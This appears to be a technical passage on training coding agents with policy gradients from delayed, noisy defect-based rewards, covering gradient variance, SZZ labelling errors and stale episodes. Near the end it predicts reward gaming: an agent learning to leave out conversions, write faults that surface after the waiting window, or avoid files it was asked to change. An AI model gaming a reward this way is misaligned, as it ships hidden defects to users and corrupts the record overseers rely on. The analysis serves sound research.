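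If the agent instead collects a reward of up to $r_{\max}$ at every step, the total can reach $H r_{\max}$. Squaring this total adds two more factors of $H$, so the bound on the variance becomes $C r_{\max}^2 H^3$. The argument follows one in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019), which also describes a common refinement called GPOMDP. GPOMDP credits each reward only to the actions that came before it, which usually reduces the variance. It makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, because every action came before that reward.

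A developer could treat a month of maintenance, with 20 changes, as one episode and use the sum of the defect penalties as its reward. If the changes are independent, the total penalty has 20 times the variance of a single one, and the sum of log-probability gradients has 20 times the expected squared length, so $V$ is 400 times as large. The true gradient is 20 times as long, so its squared length is also 400 times as large, and the noise scale per episode doesn't change. But each episode now takes 20 changes, so training needs 20 times as many changes as it would if the developer scored each one separately.

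The bound on the variance holds without any assumption about the true gradient. The linear bound on the *noise scale* also requires $\lVert g\rVert$ to stay above some fixed minimum as episodes get longer, which may not hold. Suppose doubling an episode's length halves the influence of each decision on the outcome. If each decision affects different parameters, the squared norm of the gradient halves while the variance bound doubles, so the bound on the noise scale quadruples. If all decisions affect the same parameters in the same direction, the gradient's norm stays the same and the bound on the noise scale only doubles.

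In the control problems that Wei and colleagues measured, the squared gradient grew with the horizon. It rose about thirtyfold for the pendulum between 5 and 200 actions and doubled for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. However, the score in those problems was an average over every step, so a longer episode had more actions that could improve it. When a latent defect comes from one careless line, a longer episode does not add actions that could improve the score.

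| Actions per episode | GRPO noise scale, Pendulum | GRPO noise scale, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

The noise scale does not grow linearly with the horizon. Pendulum's noise scale rises 34-fold when the horizon grows fivefold, then by only a fifth when the horizon grows eightfold. Growth looks roughly linear if only the first and last rows are compared, because the horizon grows 40-fold between them and the noise scale 41-fold and 28-fold. The researchers measured the noise scale partway through training, on different policies at each horizon, so the horizon was not the only difference. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, concludes that the variance follows no "universal horizon-only multiplier", because it also depends on the baseline, the kinds of episodes the agent produces and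 how its decisions are correlated. The survey nevertheless agrees that applying one score to more decisions gives no more information about which of them mattered.

The bound is also too loose to give an episode count. For HalfCheetah over 200 actions, the measured values of $C$ and $\lVert g\rVert$ give a bound of about 50 million, while the measured noise scale for GRPO is 4,032. The gap is partly because GRPO uses a baseline, which the bound does not cover.

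### An experiment with an adjustable horizon

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) used a task in which they could deliberately make credit assignment worse, to isolate the effect of the horizon. The agent sees a random image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and guesses the digit. It immediately gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The next image is again random, so the correct method would credit each guess only with its own reward.

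The researchers also credited each guess with the rewards for later guesses, multiplying a reward $k$ steps later by $\gamma^k$. They set $\gamma = 1 - 2/(h+1)$, where $h$ is the horizon, and varied $h$ from 1 to 256. At $h = 1$, $\gamma$ is zero and credit assignment is perfect. At $h = 256$, $\gamma$ is 0.992 and each guess gets credit for hundreds of rewards that it did not influence. Those rewards are pure noise, with a combined variance of

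$$\left(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots\right)\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac14\left(h + \tfrac1h - 2\right)\mathrm{Var}(r),$$

where $r$ is the reward for one guess. At the longest horizon, the noise has 63.5 times the variance of a single reward.

Part of the gradient variance therefore comes from the task itself and would remain even with perfect credit assignment. The rest comes from imperfect credit assignment and grows almost in proportion to the horizon $h$. Since a developer can offset an increase in variance by increasing the batch size by the same factor, the number of samples needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to $h$. If the fixed amount is 100 samples and each unit of horizon adds 1, going from a horizon of 1 to 10 raises the number of samples needed by 9%, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by 91%.

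Hilton and colleagues tested this by training image networks of different sizes for about 34 million guesses each. They counted the guesses each network needed to reach a 1% error rate, and a straight line fitted the counts closely over most of the range. The fit was poorer for larger networks and at short horizons. At the very shortest horizons, the number of guesses fell as the horizon grew, which the researchers attributed to a badly tuned setting such as the learning-rate schedule. The experiment supports linear growth at long horizons but provides little evidence about the size of the fixed part.

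The derivation assumes that each image is independent of everything the agent did before. A coding agent that opens the wrong file changes what it sees for the rest of the episode, so its later successes and failures contain information about that choice as well as noise. The digit task also needs no exploration, since the agent gets useful feedback on every guess. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part is ever negligible in realistic tasks, which matters for forecasts that assume training data grows in proportion to the horizon. They also speculate that an agent's effective horizon lengthens during training, as it masters the skills with quick feedback and has to learn from slower consequences. For example, a coding agent that has stopped making the mistakes its tests catch would have to learn from defects that appear later.

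### Batch sizes at which GRPO catches up with PPO

If long horizons make the gradient noisier, GRPO should need larger batches before it can match PPO, whose critic reduces the noise. Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Their analysis uses the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one. Let $c$ be the cosine of that angle for a method's *average* gradient, so that $c = 1$ means the method has the right direction on average. For a batch of $B$ episodes with noise scale $\nu$, the expected cosine is approximately

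$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The method with less noise tends to do better at small batch sizes, but at large ones the noise averages out and the method with the higher $c$ does better. PPO usually has the lower noise scale, but errors in its critic reduce $c$. If a longer horizon multiplied both noise scales by the same factor and left both cosines unchanged, the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO would also grow by that factor. In HalfCheetah, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003.

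The control problems were Pendulum, in which the agent swings up a pole with one motor, and HalfCheetah, in which it moves a robot with six. Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the agent received a score only at the end. The researchers repeated each run with five random seeds. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with three seeds, and a 4-billion-parameter agent on terminal tasks with one seed. The terminal agent ran shell commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests then scored the state of the machine.

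Three versions of PPO differed in how much they relied on the critic. At the first step of a long episode, the actual outcome's weight was less than 0.01% with heavy reliance, 14% with moderate and 51% with light. The table shows the smallest batch size from which GRPO led, or from which the two methods tied after PPO had led at smaller sizes. A difference counted as a lead only if it exceeded twice its standard error.

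| Task | Heavy reliance on the critic | Moderate reliance | Light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 actions | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
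| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still leads |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |
| Mathematics | GRPO leads from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal agent | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

On Pendulum, when PPO relied heavily on its critic, GRPO led at every batch size with 5-action episodes but only at the largest with 200-action episodes. The batch GRPO needed to lead grew thousands of times larger while the noise scale grew 41-fold, so noise can't be the whole explanation. The critic's accuracy also matters. HalfCheetah was an exception at 200 actions, where PPO that relied heavily on its critic lost its lead starting at a batch of only 256, although GRPO was not ahead at the largest batch.

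The terminal agent scored higher when trained with either version of PPO than with GRPO at the two smaller batch sizes. With batches of 128, GRPO averaged 29.1% across two benchmarks, against 33.8% and 32.0% for PPO with moderate and light reliance. With batches of 512, GRPO averaged 32.9%, against 37.5% and 38.8%. At 2,048, all three were within 0.6 points of each other.

Each setting has only one training seed, so nobody knows how much these scores would change if the researchers repeated the training. The published standard errors cover only repeated evaluations of the same trained model. PPO led in all four small-batch comparisons, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the exact gaps are unreliable. Only the control problems isolate the effect of the horizon, because the mathematics and terminal settings differ in model, data and reward as well as length.

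The terminal critic also had access to the hidden tests and the target state. A critic for defect rewards would have no equivalent, because nobody can supply a reference for a fault that hasn't appeared yet. This may matter less than it seems, since hiding the reference solution from the critic in the mathematics setting changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points. But that critic was still trained on thousands of accurate outcomes that arrived promptly, which a defect reward doesn't provide.

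### Later events that the agent does not control

The retailer's addresses would have been safe if the company had never opened a branch abroad. The same episode, with the same careless comparison, would then have correctly counted as clean, because nothing would have broken. After a change ships, other people and agents edit the code around it, its libraries release new versions, and customers use it in new ways. Any of these can determine whether a defect appears. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Hilton and colleagues studied consequences that appear after an episode ends, so the numbers in the following examples are assumptions.

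Suppose the agent changes a module, and ten more changes to it follow over the next 90 days. Each of the eleven changes independently has a 2% chance of causing a defect, and the developer subtracts 1 from the agent's reward for every defect in the module over that period. Each change adds $0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0196$ to the variance of the reward, so the total is 0.2156, eleven times the variance from the agent's change alone. The true gradient stays the same because the agent's decisions affect only its own change, so the noise scale also rises elevenfold. Rarity already multiplies the noise scale by 13 relative to a test-pass reward with a 50% pass rate, so the two effects together multiply it by about 140.

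The later changes add noise to the gradient, just as the later digits do in the experiment by Hilton and colleagues. The amount of noise depends on how many changes there are, not how long they take. Ten changes in one afternoon add as much noise as ten over three months, although the longer wait causes other problems.

Using a single yes-or-no penalty for the module doesn't help. The module has a 20% chance of at least one defect, and the noise scale is about 12 times as high as for the agent's change alone, because a defect in a later change can hide the effect of the agent's own. Correctly assigning each defect to the change that caused it would remove all the extra noise in this example.

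Blaming the right change for each defect doesn't remove all the noise when it takes two changes to cause a defect. Suppose 10% of the agent's changes contain a trap, such as an undocumented assumption about time zones, and each of the ten later changes has a 2.2% chance of triggering it. About one trap in five then causes a defect, which gives the usual defect rate of 2%. Even if the developer blames every defect on the trap, four out of five episodes with a trap receive no penalty. Penalizing every trap, whether or not it causes a defect, would reduce the noise scale to between a fifth and a sixth of its size. Most of this reduction is already included in the factor of 13 and shouldn't be counted twice, because traps that never cause a defect are one reason defects are rare.

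The basic policy gradient can reduce this randomness only by averaging over more episodes. A baseline or critic that uses only information from the episode can predict the average effect of later events, but not which ones will occur. Events that affect many changes in the same way are an exception. If a library upgrade makes every change from one month 5% more likely to fail, the developer can remove the effect by subtracting that month's average penalty. This doesn't work if the upgrade breaks only code written in a particular way, but then the agent should learn from the difference in outcomes.

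### Why theory allows long horizons to be cheap

Some results in reinforcement learning theory seem to contradict the idea that long horizons need many more episodes. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes needed must grow at least as some power of the horizon $H$, even if the total reward never exceeds 1. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*, disproved this for *tabular* problems, which have a finite list of states and actions. The number of episodes their algorithm needs to find a nearly optimal policy grows with the horizon only as a power of $\log H$.

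In the toy agent's case, a statistician could record every choice and compare the pass rates for each option instead of following a noisy gradient. With one candidate choice, detecting the difference between 60% and 40% takes about 190 episodes, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% chance of detection. With 300 candidates, the statistician needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but about 510 episodes are enough. The same episodes can be used for all 300 comparisons, so the number of episodes needed grows with the logarithm of the number of choices.

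Wang and colleagues reuse data in a similar way. Their algorithm records the outcome each time an agent takes a given action in a given state, then combines these records into simulated episodes for untried policies. It runs a new episode only when the records are insufficient. The number of policies it has to evaluate grows with the horizon, but the number of real episodes depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies.

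Other theorists have reduced the dependence on the horizon further. They usually measure *regret*, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes compared with the best policy. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) showed that the main term in the regret need not depend on the horizon, except logarithmically. *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) removed the horizon completely, with a bound of order $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$ for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, improved this to order $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$, ignoring logarithms. For large $K$, the first term matches the best possible rate for problems with a single decision.

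These bounds depend on the number of states instead of the horizon, which is worse for a language model. The model's state is all the text in its context. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token contexts, and each extra token multiplies that number by 100,000, so the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon. Even with 10 states and 2 actions, the term $S^8A^3$ is 800 million. The bounds are upper limits, and real problems may need far fewer samples, but they provide no useful guarantee for a coding agent.

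The algorithms also need to revisit states. A language model's context grows with every token, so it never repeats within an episode and seldom repeats between episodes, which leaves the algorithms almost no stored records to reuse. To learn from earlier episodes, the model has to generalise between states, for example by treating two different pieces of date-handling code as the same risk. The tabular theory doesn't cover this.

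Two other assumptions fit defect rewards badly. Zhou and colleagues assume that the environment responds in the same way at every step, and note that growth with the square root of the horizon is generally unavoidable when the response can vary from step to step. A project whose libraries, developers and customers change over time is closer to the varying case. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the learner knows the reward for every state and action in advance, but developers have to wait for defects to appear to learn which versions of the code are defective.

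*Horizon-Free and Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Huang, Zhong et al., 2023) comes closer to language models because its algorithm generalises between states by fitting functions to the data. The algorithm's regret does not grow as a power of the horizon. However, it relies on a regression procedure that reliably finds the best-fitting function, which training a large neural network does not guarantee. It also uses a specially weighted regression, whereas GRPO applies one score to a whole episode.

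The theory shows that the linear growth comes from how policy gradients use a single score, not from long tasks as such, though it doesn't show that the noise in GRPO's gradient is harmless. Critics and hindsight methods could reduce that growth by giving different decisions in an episode different amounts of credit. The randomness of later events is harder to remove, because even perfect credit assignment within the episode wouldn't make it possible to predict whether a retailer will open a branch abroad.

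## What missing and misassigned defect labels cost

In the retailer's case, an engineer noticed the damage, repaired the code and traced the fault to the right change. Without an oracle, a developer who trains on thousands of changes depends on the same three steps for each defect, and has to leave most of the tracing to a program. Any step can fail, and each failure adds label noise to the training data.

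### From a bug report to a blamed change

The usual tracing program is SZZ, named after the initials of the three researchers who devised it. Its labels underlie the data sets that researchers use to train defect predictors, as Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *SZZBench*, note. Sahar, Bangash and colleagues (2022), in *IRJIT*, describe the procedure, which starts from a report in the project's issue tracker:

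1. SZZ looks for the commit that fixed the fault. It recognises a fix because the commit refers to an issue that the tracker lists as fixed.
2. It compares the code before and after the fix to find the lines that the fix changed.
3. The version-control system's "blame" command shows which earlier commits introduced or modified those lines.
4. SZZ labels these commits defective if they are older than the report. All remaining commits count as clean.

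Information about a defect can be lost before SZZ starts. The customers whose parcels go astray may shop elsewhere instead of complaining, so nobody files a report. Or the engineer may repair the comparison during other work without citing an issue, so SZZ doesn't recognise the fix. In both cases, the faulty change stays recorded as clean.

Even for security faults, fixes are hard to identify. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three automatic methods for finding vulnerability fixes in the history of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A strict rule-based method and a language model both identified only 16 of the same fixes, while 113 appeared only in the rule-based list and 145 only in the language model's. A keyword search found 1,086, of which 951 appeared in neither of the other lists.

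Tracing can also fail when it starts from the right fix, because the last commit to touch a line may not be the one that broke it. If a colleague had renamed a variable in the date comparison after the agent's change, SZZ might blame the colleague's commit. If the engineer had tidied neighbouring functions in the same commit as the fix, SZZ would also blame the commits that last changed the tidied lines. Tran and colleagues show that the original SZZ and V-SZZ, a version for security faults that follows lines further back, blame different commits for one OpenSSL vulnerability. Ahluwalia, Di Penta and Falessi (2020) point out in *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* that SZZ cannot locate the origin of a bug that developers fix by adding code. If the engineer had left the comparison alone and inserted a time-zone conversion above it, SZZ would have had no old line to trace.

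Measuring how often SZZ errs is hard because it requires knowing which commit introduced each defect. Checking its output by hand reveals commits it wrongly blamed but not those it missed. For *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) searched for fixes in which developers name the commit at fault, filtered the results by hand, and scored several versions of SZZ against them. Higo and colleagues argue that an overall score on real histories cannot show why a tool fails, since each case mixes several causes. Their benchmark generates 279 artificial histories with known answers and compares each tool with 26 naive rules, such as always blaming the second commit.

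The Linux kernel's guidelines ask developers to name the faulty commit when they fix a vulnerability, which allows a rough estimate of how often automatic tracing mislabels commits. Tran and colleagues collected 156 developer-named commits from 648 fixes for their training data, then added the commits that automatic methods traced from the same fixes. The original SZZ added 160, V-SZZ added 89, and a version that uses a language model added 18. Some of the added commits may be real causes that developers didn't name. If none are, 51% of the 316 commits labeled faulty with the original SZZ are mislabeled. Those 160 errors would still be a false positive rate of only 0.2% among the roughly 76,000 other commits in the data.

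### Discovery delays and the waiting window

The best evidence on how long defects stay hidden comes from just-in-time defect prediction, which tries to flag a faulty change as soon as someone submits it. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues followed ten GitHub projects and found delays of up to 4,210 days (eleven and a half years). *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023) quotes the study as reporting a shortest delay of one day and medians typically close to or below 90 days.

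These medians include only defects that somebody found and traced. The typical delay is probably longer, because some faults are still hidden. For security faults it is far longer. Tran and colleagues timed Linux vulnerabilities from introduction to fix, and found that fewer than 3% took under a month and 68% took more than a year.

No event proves that a change is clean, so the developer has to choose a waiting window, the time allowed for a defect to appear before the change counts as clean. Sahar and colleagues distinguish three cases. If a defect appears within the window, the change is labeled defective at once. If none appears, the change is labeled clean when the window ends. If a defect appears later, the developer has to correct a label that may already have influenced training.

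A short window labels many faulty changes clean. A long one delays learning, and the examples may be out of date by the time they are used. *On the Validity of Retrospective Predictive Performance Evaluation Procedures* (Song, Minku and Yao, 2023) points out that an old example may no longer reflect how a project produces defects. Cabral and colleagues considered 90 days a good compromise, but in a project with a median delay of 90 days, this window misses half of the defects that are eventually found.

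Song and colleagues tested defect predictors on the histories of 13 GitHub projects and found that windows as short as 15 days were enough to estimate accuracy reliably. Label noise caused errors in those estimates that were always below 3%, with a median below 1%. However, the researchers collected all the labels at one late date, so the window only determined the age of the newest change they could use. Most changes were much older, so their defects had far more time to surface. A coding agent that learns from each change as soon as its window closes doesn't have this advantage.

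### Dormant defects in 19 Apache projects

*The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) measured the harm done by premature labels. A dormant defect is one that developers discover several releases after it was introduced. The study covered 19 Apache Software Foundation projects, with more than 4,000 defects and 600 releases, and labelled each class (a unit of Java code) in each release as defective or not. To determine when a defect began, the researchers used the affected version listed in the issue tracker, or SZZ if none was listed.

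The same training data was labelled twice. The first labelling used only the defects that developers had fixed by the end of the training period, which is all that a real user would know. The second used everything known by the end of the project. In BookKeeper, for instance, one class looked clean in releases seven and eight, but a defect discovered after release eleven showed that it had been faulty in both.

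In the median project, the early labelling marked 46% of the defective classes as clean. The share ranged from 2% in Chukwa to 82% in Tajo. These percentages come from the published counts, because the paper's "Loss" column gives the share that kept the defective label. The true losses are probably higher, since the later labelling also misses defects nobody has found yet. To limit this problem, the researchers discarded the newest half of each project's releases. But Ahluwalia and colleagues report from earlier work that even after this step, more than a quarter of defective classes went unidentified in most projects.

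Falessi and colleagues then trained 15 classifiers on each version of the labels. With the early labels, recall, the share of defective classes that a classifier finds, fell by a median of about 90%. Precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, didn't change significantly. This is mostly because a classifier trained on fewer defects issues fewer warnings. The 90% drop doesn't apply directly to a coding agent trained with a policy gradient, because the agent issues no warnings. It matters more if the developer trains a second model to predict defects and uses its predictions as a reward.

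Part of the damage was reversible. Removing the classes labelled clean in the newest release, where premature labels are most common, raised recall by 41% and precision by 17% on average. Removing them from the last two releases raised recall by 67% but barely changed precision. Removing them from the last four still raised recall by 29% but lowered precision by 39%. Waiting for better labels helped until the remaining data became too old and scarce.

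### How label errors weaken the signal

The cost of these errors depends on two numbers. The missed share $m$ is the probability that the record shows a defective change as clean. The false-blame rate $f$ is the probability that it shows a clean change as defective. (The letter $f$ no longer stands for the log-odds of a defect.) If the true defect rate is $p$, the rate in the record is

$$\tilde p = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1-m-f)\,p.$$

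If $m$ and $f$ don't depend on what the agent does, only $p$ changes when the model's parameters change, so

$$\nabla \tilde p = (1-m-f)\,\nabla p.$$

The gradient keeps its direction but shrinks by the factor $1-m-f$. If $m$ and $f$ add up to 1, the record has no connection with the truth and the gradient vanishes. Since the variance of the recorded reward is $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$, label noise multiplies the noise scale by

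$$\frac{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}{(1-m-f)^2\;p\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose the record misses half of all defects and wrongly marks 1% of clean changes as defective. If 200 of 10,000 test-passing changes are defective, the record catches 100 of them and also marks 98 of the 9,800 clean changes. Almost half of the 198 marked changes are therefore clean, but the recorded defect rate doesn't reveal this because it is 1.98%, close to the true 2%. These errors shorten the gradient to 49% of the length it would have with correct labels. The variance barely changes, so the noise scale rises by a factor of about 4.

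Measuring progress also takes more episodes. If the true defect rate falls from 2% to 1%, the recorded rate falls only from 1.98% to 1.49%. Confirming this drop takes about 11,100 episodes per version, compared with 2,300 with perfect labels, because false blame doesn't decline as the agent improves. At the 1% target, two-thirds of the blamed changes caused no defect, and label noise multiplies the noise scale by about 6.

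| Missed share | False-blame rate | Innocent among blamed changes | Noise scale relative to perfect labels | Episodes per version to confirm a drop from 2% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2,300 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 | 4,700 |
| 0% | 1% | 33% | 1.5 | 3,900 |
| 50% | 1% | 49% | 4.1 | 11,100 |
| 75% | 1% | 66% | 13 | 36,500 |
| 50% | 5% | 83% | 14 | 41,400 |

A false-blame rate of 1% does so much harm because only 2% of changes are defective, which leaves 49 clean changes for every defective one. The same rate matters little when the outcome is common. If half of all episodes failed their tests and the record marked 1% of the passing ones as failures, training would need only 2% more episodes. At the 2% defect rate, it needs 50% more, even if the record misses no defects. For a more serious kind of defect that occurs in 0.1% of changes, a record with $m = 50\%$ and $f =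 1\%$ would multiply the noise scale by 43, and 95% of the blamed changes would not have that defect.

These calculations treat 2% as the rate of all latent defects, but the running example originally counted only those found within about 90 days. If the same number appear later, the true rate is 4%, and label noise multiplies the noise scale by about 3 instead of 4.

The formula can also be used to compare waiting windows. Suppose defects are found at a constant rate with a median delay of 90 days, and the false-blame rate is 1%. A 30-day window then misses 79% of defects and multiplies the noise scale by about 18. The factor is 4 for a 90-day window and 2.3 for a 180-day window. Real delays vary much more than this, since a constant rate would make a delay of eleven years practically impossible. In practice, a 30-day window would probably miss fewer defects than calculated here, and a 180-day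 window more.

The false-blame rate is the least certain of the assumptions. It depends on how many fixes a project makes and how often each trace goes wrong. If one change in ten is a fix and one fix in ten is traced to a clean change, the rate is about 1%, but that assumes a careful record. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a file-overlap rule before checking for genuine repairs, about four in five of the changes it flagged had needed no fix. Chitsazian and colleagues list 20 open-source projects in which the record marks between 21% and 47% of all changes as defective. Some of those labels are correct, because the histories run for years and may include minor bugs. But if even 10% of clean changes were wrongly blamed, and the record still missed half the defects, the noise scale would be about 31 times as high as with perfect labels.

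Checking the blamed changes by hand would take comparatively little work. In the worked example, engineers would have to review 198 of the 10,000 changes. If they cleared every wrongly blamed one, the factor would fall from about 4 to 2, so the reviews would help about as much as collecting another 10,000 changes.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The attenuation formula assumes that label errors are random, meaning that nothing the agent does affects $m$ or $f$. Such errors increase the number of samples needed but don't change what the agent learns on average. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. If the error in each reward averages zero and is independent of what the agent saw and did, the gradient estimate remains correct on average. The errors only add variance,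 with an upper bound inversely proportional to the number of episodes.

Raw label errors don't average zero, because a defective change can only look better than it is and a clean one only worse. Rescaling solves this problem. Let $\tilde y$ be 1 if the record blames a change and 0 otherwise, and $y$ the same for the truth. Then

$$\frac{\tilde y - f}{1-m-f} = y + \eta,$$

where the error $\eta$ averages zero for clean and defective changes alike. Subtracting $f$ acts as a baseline and the division acts as a larger step size, so neither affects the noise scale. In the worked example, $\eta$ has a variance of 0.061, about three times the 0.0196 of the true defect signal, and two-thirds of it comes from clean changes. One condition of the theorem still fails, because the error varies much more for defective changes than for clean ones. The average gradient stays correct anyway, since that only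 requires the error to average zero for every episode.

Results from defect prediction are consistent with this. Tran and colleagues trained six models to predict which commits introduce vulnerabilities, using 28 data sets with different labelling methods. When the task was to rank commits by risk, labels from traditional SZZ methods remained competitive with those from developers, even though SZZ flags many extra commits. The OpenSSL evidence is weaker than the Linux evidence because V-SZZ itself supplied the correct answers for OpenSSL.

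If the agent's behaviour does affect the error rates, differentiating the recorded defect rate gives two more terms:

$$\nabla \tilde p = (1-m-f)\,\nabla p \;-\; p\,\nabla m \;+\; (1-p)\,\nabla f.$$

The agent can lower its recorded defect rate by causing fewer defects, by causing defects that are less likely to be recorded, or by avoiding the kinds of change that are often falsely blamed for defects. Training would reward all three almost equally in the worked example, where halving the true defect rate lowers the recorded rate by 0.49 percentage points, raising the missed share from 50% to 75% lowers it by 0.50 points, and halving the false-blame rate lowers it by 0.49 points.

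Running more episodes doesn't reduce the two unwanted terms. Timor and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is the variance divided by the number of episodes, plus the squared length of the gradient of the bias. Only the first part shrinks with more episodes. A constant bias would be harmless because its gradient is zero. For example, if every change had the same 1% chance of false blame, the agent couldn't affect that chance by acting differently, so it would learn nothing from the false blame.

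False blame probably falls more often on heavily used code, however, because developers edit that code often and each fix gives SZZ another chance to blame a harmless earlier change. Heavy use also exposes real defects sooner, so a fault in the retailer's checkout page is more likely to appear within the waiting window than the same fault in a yearly tax report. Both effects would teach an agent that changing heavily used code is dangerous. It might then add a new function beside an old one instead of repairing the old one, or leave the riskiest files alone when the task required changing them.

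The missed share can also depend on how the agent writes code. SZZ cannot trace a fix that only adds lines, so it tends to miss faults of omission, such as a forgotten time-zone conversion or a missing check for empty input. The agent could therefore reduce its penalties by leaving out a conversion instead of risking a wrong one that would be penalised once somebody corrected it, even if customers lost just as many parcels. Similarly, a fixed waiting window favours faults that appear after it closes. The agent need not understand SZZ or intend to conceal anything, because the policy gradient reinforces whatever receives fewer penalties.

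These are predictions from the formula, and the studies of SZZ and dormant defects did not train agents on their labels. If such a shift did happen, the developer could not identify it from the defect record, because the recorded rate falls from 1.98% to about 1.5% in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, engineers would have to examine a sample of changes, including some recorded as clean.

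## What happens when the reward arrives months later

Waiting does not by itself make a gradient estimate noisier. Suppose an oracle identifies every defective change correctly, but only 90 days after it ships. A developer who collects a batch of episodes, leaves the model unchanged and calculates the gradient on day 90 gets the same estimate and noise scale as with immediate rewards. But the delay means the developer must either update the model only a few times or update it with episodes from older versions.

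### How the wait limits the number of updates

In on-policy training, every update uses episodes from the current version of the model, so the episodes for one update can't begin until the previous update is finished. Wei and colleagues trained their terminal agents for 200 updates. With a 90-day wait before each one, an on-policy run of that length would take

$$200 \times 90 = 18{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 49 \text{ years}.$$

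Test rewards can be slow too. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) reports that one round of attempts at SWE-bench tasks can take more than 100 minutes. At 100 minutes per round and one round per update, 200 updates take about two weeks.

Larger batches help only up to a point, because even a noise-free run needs $S_{\min}$ updates. With the earlier value of $S_{\min} = 100$, a run would take 25 years even with unlimited episodes. In two years, a developer could make only eight updates.

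The alternative is to keep updating the model while the outcomes of earlier episodes are still unknown. If the agent ships changes every day and the developer updates the model once a day from day 90, the developer will finish 200 updates by about day 290. But the first 90 updates use episodes from the starting model, and the other 110 use episodes from a model that is 90 updates old. At the five-hour update cycle the code-editor company Cursor has used, 90 days would span 432 updates. Limiting the lag to four updates, as Wei and colleagues did for their agents, would mean updating about every 22 days, and the run would take 12 years.

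*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) splits this lag into a part that builds up while an attempt runs and a part that builds up while the finished attempt waits to be used. Better scheduling can shorten the wait when computers cause it. With a defect reward, nearly all of the lag is waiting, and scheduling can't make a defect appear sooner.

### Importance weights and clipping

The usual correction for old episodes is an *importance weight*, which compares how likely the new and old models are to produce the same actions. If $\beta$ is the old model and $\pi_\theta$ the new one, the policy gradient is

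$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\beta}\left[ w(\tau)\,R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right], \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Actions that the new model takes more often than the old one get more weight, which makes the average correct for the new model. The developer can compute these weights without keeping the old model by recording each token's probability when the episode runs.

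The weight causes difficulty because it multiplies the probability ratios for every choice in the episode. Suppose the old agent chose between two options with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 55% of the time. The ratio is 1.1 for the first option and 0.9 for the second. Over the old episodes, the ratio averages 1 and its square averages 1.01. For $H$ independent choices like this, the square of the weight averages $1.01^H$, which is about 2.7 for 100 choices, 20 for 300 and 21,000 for 1,000.

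Dividing the number of old episodes by this average gives roughly the number of fresh episodes they are worth. With 300 choices, 1,000 old episodes are worth about 50 fresh ones, which would contain about one defect at a 2% defect rate. If the new agent chooses the first option 60% of the time, the average squared weight over 300 choices is about 130,000, and a few episodes with very large weights determine the estimate.

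PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token only by its own ratio. They also clip the ratio, usually to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A penalised token stops contributing to the gradient once the new model is less than 0.8 times as likely as the old one to choose it, and a rewarded token stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2. This limits the variance but biases the gradient, because it omits the clipped tokens and doesn't account for how unlikely the new model is to reach a given point in the episode.

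Clipped tokens are often important ones. Zheng and colleagues examined 90 million training tokens from a run with data 256 updates old, and found that the ratio was furthest from 1 where the model's predictions had been least certain. Words that begin a step of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", were among the most frequently clipped. When they removed clipping, the model learned much faster at first, sometimes as fast as with fresh data, and then collapsed.

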